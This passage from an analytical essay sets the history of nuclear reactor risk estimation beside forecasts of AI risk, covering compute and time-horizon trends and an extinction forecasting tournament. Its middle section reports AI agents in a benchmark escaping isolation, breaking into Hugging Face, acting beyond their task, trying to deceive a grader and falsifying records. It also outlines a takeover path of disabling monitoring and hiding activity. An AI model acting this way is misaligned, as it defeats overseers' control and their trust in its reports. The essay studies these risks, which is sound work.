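The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American power companies, defended the study's core-melt estimate. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, it argued that any optimism in the study's results amounted to a factor of less than four, and that the results were more likely too pessimistic. A factor of four would mean one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years. EPRI agreed with the reviewers on most other issues, so the dispute was mainly about how wrong an incomplete model could be.

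### Common-cause failure and the Browns Ferry fire

Reactor designers rely on backups. If an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in 100, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if one in every 100 failures of the first safeguard has a cause that also disables the other two, the chance of losing all three is at least 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. Better safeguards of the same kind would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause.

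On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed how this can happen. Workers looking for air leaks with an open flame started the fire in a room full of cables beneath the control room. It damaged the cables of both safety systems and their backups, according to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), and disabled every emergency core cooling system on one reactor and most of those on another. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the water in the first reactor fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet while operators rigged up a water supply using a pump meant for another purpose. *The Browns Ferry Fire*, on the website What is Nuclear, estimates that they had about an hour left before the core would have been exposed.

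Rules already required the plant's owner to keep the cables of redundant systems apart, but the builders had not followed them everywhere. A fault tree based on the design drawings would have shown the systems as separate. Lewis and colleagues also point out that nobody reading WASH-1400 would have identified fire as an important way for accidents to start.

The team had tried to allow for common causes, but the reviewers found its main technique for doing so indefensible. To estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail, the team calculated a lower figure by assuming that rods fail independently. With a failure rate of about one in 10,000 per rod, this gave one in a trillion. For an upper figure, it assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail 1 per cent of the time, which gave one in a million. It then took the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures'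 product, and got one in a billion. The ordinary average is about 500 times higher. No evidence supported either average, and the reviewers thought the team should have reported only a range.

They recommended a more practical defence. Most of the causes that can disable several pieces of equipment at once belong to a short list that includes fires, earthquakes, floods, sabotage and human error. Plant owners can guard against each one without knowing every combination of equipment it might disable.

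### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about ten weeks after the NRC disavowed the summary, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting coolant escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to believe the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

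The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island combined a transient, a small loss of coolant and human error. Rasmussen's team had named all three as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was still neglecting these risks in its research and regulation. The study's reputation recovered after the accident because its ranking of dangers had proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk.

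The team had modelled the operators less successfully. Its event trees could include a person who forgot a step or left a valve in the wrong position, but they were much less suited to a crew that misunderstood the situation and switched off a working safety system. The 1978 review had warned that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyse.

The team was too pessimistic, however, in expecting that a molten core would eventually melt through the concrete floor of the containment building. At Three Mile Island the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel and very little radioactivity escaped, although this also depended on operators restoring the cooling in time.

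The accident also came earlier than the study's rate would suggest. Even if American plants had accumulated 500 reactor-years by then, that rate would have given only a 2.5 per cent chance of a core melt in that time. But one accident is not enough to show whether the rate was wrong, and the next core melt might have been decades away.

### Learning from near misses

Accident precursor analysis lets regulators learn about core melts before one happens. A precursor is an event in which some of the failures needed for a core melt occurred. The analyst returns to the event tree, sets the probability of each of those failures to one, and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If an event disabled two of the three safeguards in the example above and left the third unaffected, the chance of an accident was one in 100.

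Adding up these chances and dividing by the reactor-years in which the events occurred gives a rough accident rate. Ten events with a one in 100 chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, would suggest one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. Near misses of this kind are far more common than accidents. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in 100, the first two fail together about 100 times for every time all three fail.

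The NRC published a study of this kind in June 1982. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, analysts screened 19,400 reports that plant operators had filed between 1969 and 1979. They examined 529 events in detail, classed 169 as precursors and judged 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first, with a core-damage probability of 100 per cent, and the Browns Ferry fire ranked second.

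Such a ranking still relies on the event tree to estimate the chance of the failures that did not happen, and analysts can easily treat an event with a definite cause as random. Rasmussen's team put the chance that the Browns Ferry fire would lead to a core melt at about one in 300. Four relief valves had stopped working after five and a half hours, and the team treated that time as random, calculating a 63 per cent chance that they would have failed sooner. The valves stopped because they ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and operators had used it up. Lewis and colleagues compare the team's reasoning to saying that a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

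### Prediction and experience

The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, that should have produced about one core melt. There have been three major accidents with core damage: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so the total is three if counted by accident and five if counted by reactor.

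| How Fukushima counts | Core melts | Observed rate | Compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one event | 3 | about 1 in 6,700 reactor-years | 3 times as high |
| As three reactors | 5 | 1 in 4,000 reactor-years | 5 times as high |

If the study's rate were correct and accidents were independent, three or more core melts would have a probability of about 8 per cent, and five or more a probability of about 0.4 per cent. Three would be unlucky but believable, whereas five would normally be enough to reject the prediction. However, the meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent, because a single tsunami knocked out power to all three reactors. Counting reactors gives the right figure for how often an average reactor melts down, which is what Rasmussen's team estimated, but counting events is fairer when testing that estimate statistically. The two counts differ because of a common-cause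 effect, which an analysis of one reactor at a time cannot capture.

The worldwide comparison is also partly unfair to the study, which covered only American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s, because Chernobyl had a very different design. The United States has had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, about four times the predicted rate, but even if the prediction were exactly right, there would have been a 22 per cent chance of at least one accident. However, the count omits several smaller fuel-melting accidents in early reactors of other designs, and many safety improvements since 1975 should have lowered the rate.

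The observed rates fall within the team's factor of five or at its edge, and close to EPRI's limit of four. The estimate was therefore probably too low, but by far less than the earlier guesses of one in a million or one in 100 million were. The reviewers were still right to distrust the error bounds in 1978, because nothing known at the time justified such a narrow range.

### Why the method improved

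Reactor analysts could correct their mistakes because many similar plants kept running. Each year of operation added records of pumps that failed to start and valves that stuck, so measured failure rates could gradually replace judgement. When the team found a dangerous weakness in a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction, engineers could deal with it in every reactor with the same arrangement. Near misses also revealed hazards that the trees had left out, such as the fire at Browns Ferry.

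None of this would have happened reliably without a regulator. Operators had to report failures even when nobody was hurt, and the NRC could compare the reports across companies and order changes. The NRC later updated WASH-1400 in a study called NUREG-1150. In 1989, its staff set up a committee of American and foreign experts to review the new study, a kind of scrutiny the original had lacked. The NRC now uses calculated probabilities alongside engineering judgement when it makes rules.

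Superintelligence has no operating record, so any precursors would have to come from incidents with today's much weaker AI systems, which may not fail in the same ways.

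## What the record of existing AI systems says about superintelligence

Researchers have plenty of data on how much computation it takes to train existing AI systems, how long a task these systems can complete, and how they go wrong. Forecasters have tried to draw conclusions about more capable systems from each kind of data. In the biological anchors model, they used estimates of the computation in the human brain to estimate when very powerful AI would arrive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, and forecasters extrapolate the trend. AI incident reports might show how a worse failure would begin, as near misses do for nuclear reactors.

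### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a model to estimate when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), a lower bar than superintelligence. *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains TAI as AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which probably means AI about as intelligent as a person.

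The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train an AI that performs about as much.
3. Lower that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Project how much computation a developer could buy each year, given falling prices and growing budgets.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

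The second step is the most speculative. An AI learns from feedback on many attempts, and each attempt at a year-long task uses far more computation than one at a task of a few seconds. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for AI that can plan over seconds, weeks or years. She also used very different anchors, including all the computation that animal brains have performed over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, she spread 90 per cent of her confidence across the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

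Ajeya Cotra's median estimate for when transformative AI would become affordable was 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that she had moved it to 2040 by 2022.

### Why 2052 now looks too late

Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so forecasts of its arrival date can't be tested, but their inputs can. In 2025 John Crox used Epoch AI's measurements to check the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, while the forecasts had assumed about 1.3 times.

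A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. The largest AI in 2020 had taken about 10²³ calculations to train. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵, or 10¹² times as many.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Growth as forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Growth as forecast, but TAI needs ten times as much | 3.6-fold | 23 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
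| All growth rates corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the computation required delays the forecast date by less than two years, while the error in the estimate of algorithmic progress changes it by more than eight. Critics had mostly attacked the anchors used to estimate the computation, which look strange but have little effect on the date. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's full model, its median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

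Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI that nobody has trained. Later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The image task was easy, and most of the simple improvements had already been made by the time researchers measured progress on it.

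This was mainly parameter uncertainty. The structure of the model has held up so far, since AI has improved largely through more computation and more efficient use of it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single values for key growth rates instead of distributions. This made its range of dates too narrow, and it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. A Monte Carlo simulation with a range for algorithmic progress that reflected the real uncertainty would have given early dates more weight and shown how much the forecast depended on that one number.

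The corrected date of 2030 is also unconfirmed. Many current forecasts agree with it, but they draw on the same recent growth in AI. Crox's correction also leaves the second step untested, because nobody knows whether an AI trained with a brain-like amount of computation would be transformative. Even a perfect date would leave out most of what a risk analyst needs, because the model doesn't cover whether people could control the AI or what harm it might do.

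### METR's time horizon

METR compares AI systems with people by measuring how long people take to do the tasks that the systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study, describes the procedure. METR had people attempt software tasks, with extra pay for speed or success, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gave the tasks to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50 per cent time horizon.

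GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. METR puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its regularly updated web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is at least 270 times GPT-4's horizon, or eight doublings in roughly three years.

Forecasters who extend this trend have to choose which year to start from. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the data since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The table applies each rate to a model with a 16-hour horizon. A working month here is 167 hours and a working year 2,000 hours.

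| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Time until a one-month horizon | Time until a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

Starting the trend line at a later date gives more weight to current methods. Around 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which may have permanently raised the rate of progress. But a later start also leaves fewer models to fit, so a few unusual results can change the line more.

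The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

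METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50 per cent, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the best models now complete most of the long ones. Harder tasks are expensive to create because people have to complete them too. The original study gave people at most eight hours per task, so it could not have timed a two-day task. METR also warns that it has limited capacity and may test new models late or skip them.

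Another group of testers had the same problem in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used a different set of 37 benchmarks to measure how well OpenAI's newest model answers without first writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them. The usual curve no longer fitted well, so the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks to get a rough estimate.

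A 50 per cent horizon is also a poor measure of reliability. Suppose that a model with a 16-hour horizon is equally likely at every point in a task to make a mistake that causes it to fail. It would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Such a model might disappoint an employer but still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly and may need to succeed only once.

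The time horizon has a more basic limit as a guide to superintelligence. It measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so it doesn't apply to tasks that no person can do. A forecaster can use it to estimate when AI will complete tasks that take a person a year, but no point on the scale corresponds to an AI more intelligent than people in all respects.

### Narrow and general failures

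The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has collected examples of AI failures going back decades, argues that these failures are also a limited guide to superintelligence because they come from narrow systems, which can fail only at their own tasks. A spam filter may lose an important email and a driverless car may crash, but the damage is mostly confined to that task, and engineers can repair the system afterwards. A general system could cause harm in any field. If it were also more capable than the people in charge of it, it might stop them from correcting it, and they might not be able to recover from its first serious failure.

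If Yampolskiy is right, a long record of recoveries is weak evidence of safety. People can compile a list of AI failures only if they have survived all of them. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same gap in the collider argument.

However, an AI's failure is not irreversible just because the AI is general. Today's language models can write software, translate and plan, and people have still been able to shut them down after they failed. The argument depends on loss of control, which requires an AI that can resist correction and tries to. Incidents with existing systems are therefore most informative when they show how an AI behaves towards its safeguards.

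### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) try to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but the agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

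Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it went beyond their assigned task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents refused to take part.

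Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But in their reasoning they assumed that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

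OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. METR's explanation is more troubling for anyone who relies on test results. METR also found that about 7 per cent of the agents' records contained false entries made by the agents. All the cases it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

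OpenAI also responded slowly. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI restarted the tests after repairs, and connected its own agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

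Some of OpenAI's findings suggest that better precautions would have prevented the incident. The company had not run its usual monitoring on these tests. It says its current monitoring system, which it has strengthened since the incident, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. When it repeated the tests with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The incident shows what these models can do when safeguards are missing, but it is poor evidence of how often AI in public use would behave this way.

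Cotra, one of the METR investigators, takes a much darker view in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She compares the incident with typical cases from six months earlier, in which single agents altered a test or opened an answer file, and writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will be capable of running secretly inside an AI company. She thinks they could then disable the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of its research. The July agents made little effort to hide from people because they were concentrating on the grader. Cotra fears that later agents will hide better, and that there may not be another warning as clear as this one.

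### What a precursor analysis would need

Cotra's 50 per cent describes how far the incident had progressed towards a takeover, whereas the NRC's accident precursor analysis would estimate the chance that the incident could have continued to a full takeover.

To calculate that chance, the analyst needs an event tree that continues from the break-in to loss of control. Suppose, for illustration, that three safeguards remained: the agents had no aim beyond their tests, staff could detect them, and staff could shut them down. Suppose also that each fails one time in ten. All three then fail one time in 1,000 if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together from a common cause, such as a more capable model that hides its activity and copies itself elsewhere. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's provides a basis for choosing between these figures, and experts also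 disagree about which branches belong in the tree.

The analyst also needs to know how many opportunities there were for an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 earlier incidents in which agents from leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The analyst can't calculate a rate from those incidents without the number of comparable runs. The Hugging Face attack is also hard to count because the agents involved influenced each other through a shared message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and 700 joined the attack. Counting them as 700 independent failures would repeat the mistake of treating the three meltdowns at Fukushima as unrelated.

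Incidents also differ in severity. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) rates them on two scales: how far an agent knowingly exceeded its permitted scope, and what it did to avoid detection. These ratings could help an analyst choose which incidents to examine, much as NRC analysts selected precursors from thousands of operators' reports. They do not measure how close an incident came to catastrophe, since an agent might skilfully hide a trivial shortcut or make no attempt to hide a dangerous one.

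An analyst also needs to know what caused the failure to judge whether it could occur in later models. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. They could then test whether training had rewarded the behaviour and whether a proposed remedy would remove it. The July investigation had much less access. The researchers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the origin of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's planned remedies. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, between 13 and 19 July.

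There was also far too much material for people to read, so METR's team relied on AI agents to analyse the records. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. Reactor analysts did not face this kind of common-cause problem, because they did not rely on one valve for the records of how another valve of the same design had failed.

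The investigation was also voluntary, unlike the failure reports that reactor operators had to file. OpenAI invited the investigators, set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. METR praised the company's openness and stood by its own conclusions, but acknowledged considering whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A collection of voluntary reports will probably contain too few incidents from companies that look less carefully or disclose less.

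### How test results can mislead

Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can score. Software suits them because a program either passes a test or fails it, whereas a research strategy may take years to evaluate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as improving scores on AI research benchmarks, from "broad" ones that matter across the economy. Narrow abilities could advance quickly while broad ones lag, and benchmark trends would then overstate progress towards superintelligence.

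Cheating can also exaggerate progress. A score measures ability only if the model did the task, and the ExploitGym agents worked hard to make it look as if they had done it.

Other errors make AI look weaker than it is. If a model has nearly completed a benchmark, the benchmark cannot measure how much more the model can do. Tests of single agents would also have missed the important things that agents did together in July. METR thinks the agents achieved several things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

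### Does AI speed up AI research?

All these trends come from a period in which people did most AI research. If AI takes over more of that work, progress could outpace these trends. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot measure this effect and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages. The company has also reported that it has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

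These findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The actual effect could be smaller if people spend time checking Claude's work, or larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when such help would become self-sustaining. By this they mean that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Two feedback loops matter in their basic model. In one, existing algorithms make it easier or harder to discover better ones. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to improve the algorithms further. They describe the strength of each link with an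 elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

a + (b × c) > 1

In the sum *a* + *bc*, *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, *b* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and *c* is the effect of AI capability on algorithmic research. With invented values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Research output still rises, but less than in proportion to what researchers have already achieved, so the percentage growth rate falls. If *c* doubles to 1, the total becomes 1.1 and the percentage growth rate rises.

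They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The feedback loop is therefore probably too weak to sustain itself at present, but they find that it is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

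Several bottlenecks could keep it below the threshold. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and more capable AI might not make up for a shortage of it. AI might also lack the judgement to choose promising research questions, which would leave human labour as the limit. Even above the threshold, one of these shortages could eventually stop the acceleration.

The 9 per cent estimate rests on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR has found such reports hard to interpret. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) judged that the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion of very low risk from automated research. According to METR, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because Claude had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. METR also objected that Anthropic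 had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

The speed of AI progress may not be enough to tell whether AI self-improvement has begun to amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a process in which each improvement leads to further improvements in the next generation of AI. The process amplifies itself when this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research. In the model, amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast without it, for example because companies are buying more computing power. An analyst looking only at METR's trend could mistake one situation for the other. Measurements inside companies, such as how much each improvement contributes to the next model, would be more informative.

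### Is progress continuous enough to learn from?

Forecasters who rely on trends reply that AI has advanced fairly smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that a fundamentally new method would make the calculations in biological anchors irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such method had appeared by 2026. It identifies only two clear breaks in the trends, one in the growth of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. Neither made the old measurements useless. If this continues, each generation of AI will be only somewhat more capable than the last, and developers can look for dangerous behaviour while they can still correct it.

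The record supports this reply on average capability but is less reassuring about behaviour. Cotra had studied AI progress for years, yet when she saw the records of the Hugging Face incident, she found that she had misunderstood it in several ways. The agents' abilities may have grown gradually, but hundreds of them acted together once they could communicate. A smooth trend in the performance of single agents did not indicate when this would happen.

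Smooth progress gives developers time to learn, but they also have to act on what they see. OpenAI first noticed the improvised message board in late May and connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, about eight weeks later. At METR's fastest estimate, time horizons double in less than 13 weeks, so that delay lasted more than half a doubling period.

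## The 2022 forecasting tournament on human extinction

When analysts have no failure data, they usually ask experts for probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tried this on an unusually large scale. It recruited 169 people to estimate the risk of human extinction by 2100 and had them argue about their estimates for four months.

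### Earlier predictions about AI

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and both looked like older predictions whose dates had already passed.

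Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research showing that experts do best on tasks that recur often and give quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets no feedback until it is too late to improve.

The 95 predictions also came from people who had chosen to publish a date, and people who think the date is unknowable rarely do. A tournament reduces this problem by asking every participant the same precisely worded questions.

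### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Eighty participants were experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI and most of the others in nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-term risks in general. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people who had made exceptionally accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The questions in those tournaments, such as who would win a foreign election, had usually resolved within a year or two.

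Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The tournament then had four stages:

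1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which debated the questions again.
4. Each team saw another team's forecasts and could revise its own a last time.

Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The institute also set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. It could not do the same for questions about 2100, so it asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest.

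### What the two groups predicted

The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the row's subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Natural events, such as an asteroid impact, cause extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% |
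| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The two groups agreed on asteroids and other natural dangers, so the experts were not simply gloomier about everything. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) finds the same pattern in the other questions. Both groups used past data on the climate and disease outbreaks sensibly and in similar ways, but they disagreed about events that had never happened.

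The experts and superforecasters also agreed more about AI's abilities than about its effects. The median expert expected "advanced AI", which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster in 2060. But AI experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3 per cent. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the extinction risk assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, which was still six times as high as the superforecasters'.

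The true risk need not lie between the two medians. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and that three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major danger. Recruiting the experts differently might have changed their median.

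### Why the groups did not converge

At the start, AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 6 per cent and superforecasters put it at 0.5 per cent. During the tournament, the experts halved their estimate and the superforecasters lowered theirs slightly. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and the ratio between the estimates fell from 12 to about 8. An eightfold difference still has a large effect on any calculation of expected loss. Persuasion may explain little of the change. Karger suggests that news of growing interest in AI safety could explain it, and about half of the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

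Part of the trouble was practical, because participants had to cover dozens of questions through written comments on a website. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, would have preferred to focus on a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He recalled that many colleagues suspected the latest progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. According to Astral Codex Ten, his one clear success in the discussions was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect.

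Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. The views of perfectly rational people who shared all their evidence should have moved closer together. Participants behaved more like people looking for confirmation of what they already believed, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. In support, the organisers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other people were.

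The contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts is weak evidence for this explanation, because anyone who honestly expects the danger to come late would show the same contrast. The misjudgement of other people's views is better evidence, because the organisers could check those guesses against the answers people actually gave. Neither finding shows that the superforecasters reasoned better, and their long record of accuracy may have given them little reason to reconsider.

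### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute tested whether more time and a narrower subject would help. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. They spent eight weeks on AI alone. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Participants estimated the chance by 2100 of an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

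The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six said their reason was the attention AI had started getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, so they were responding to news rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor understanding does not explain why their estimates stayed so far apart.

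Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sceptics put the chance of the body reaching that conclusion at roughly 1 per cent. If it did, their estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, but only to about 1 per cent.

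The disagreement was largely about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of a wider set of disasters that included a halving of the population, and the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance. A forecast for 2100 therefore depends on both how dangerous the forecaster thinks AI is and how soon they expect the danger to arrive.

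The rest of the gap came from differences in general assumptions that no single fact could settle. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived on their continents, and was also readier to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

### Which forecasts came true

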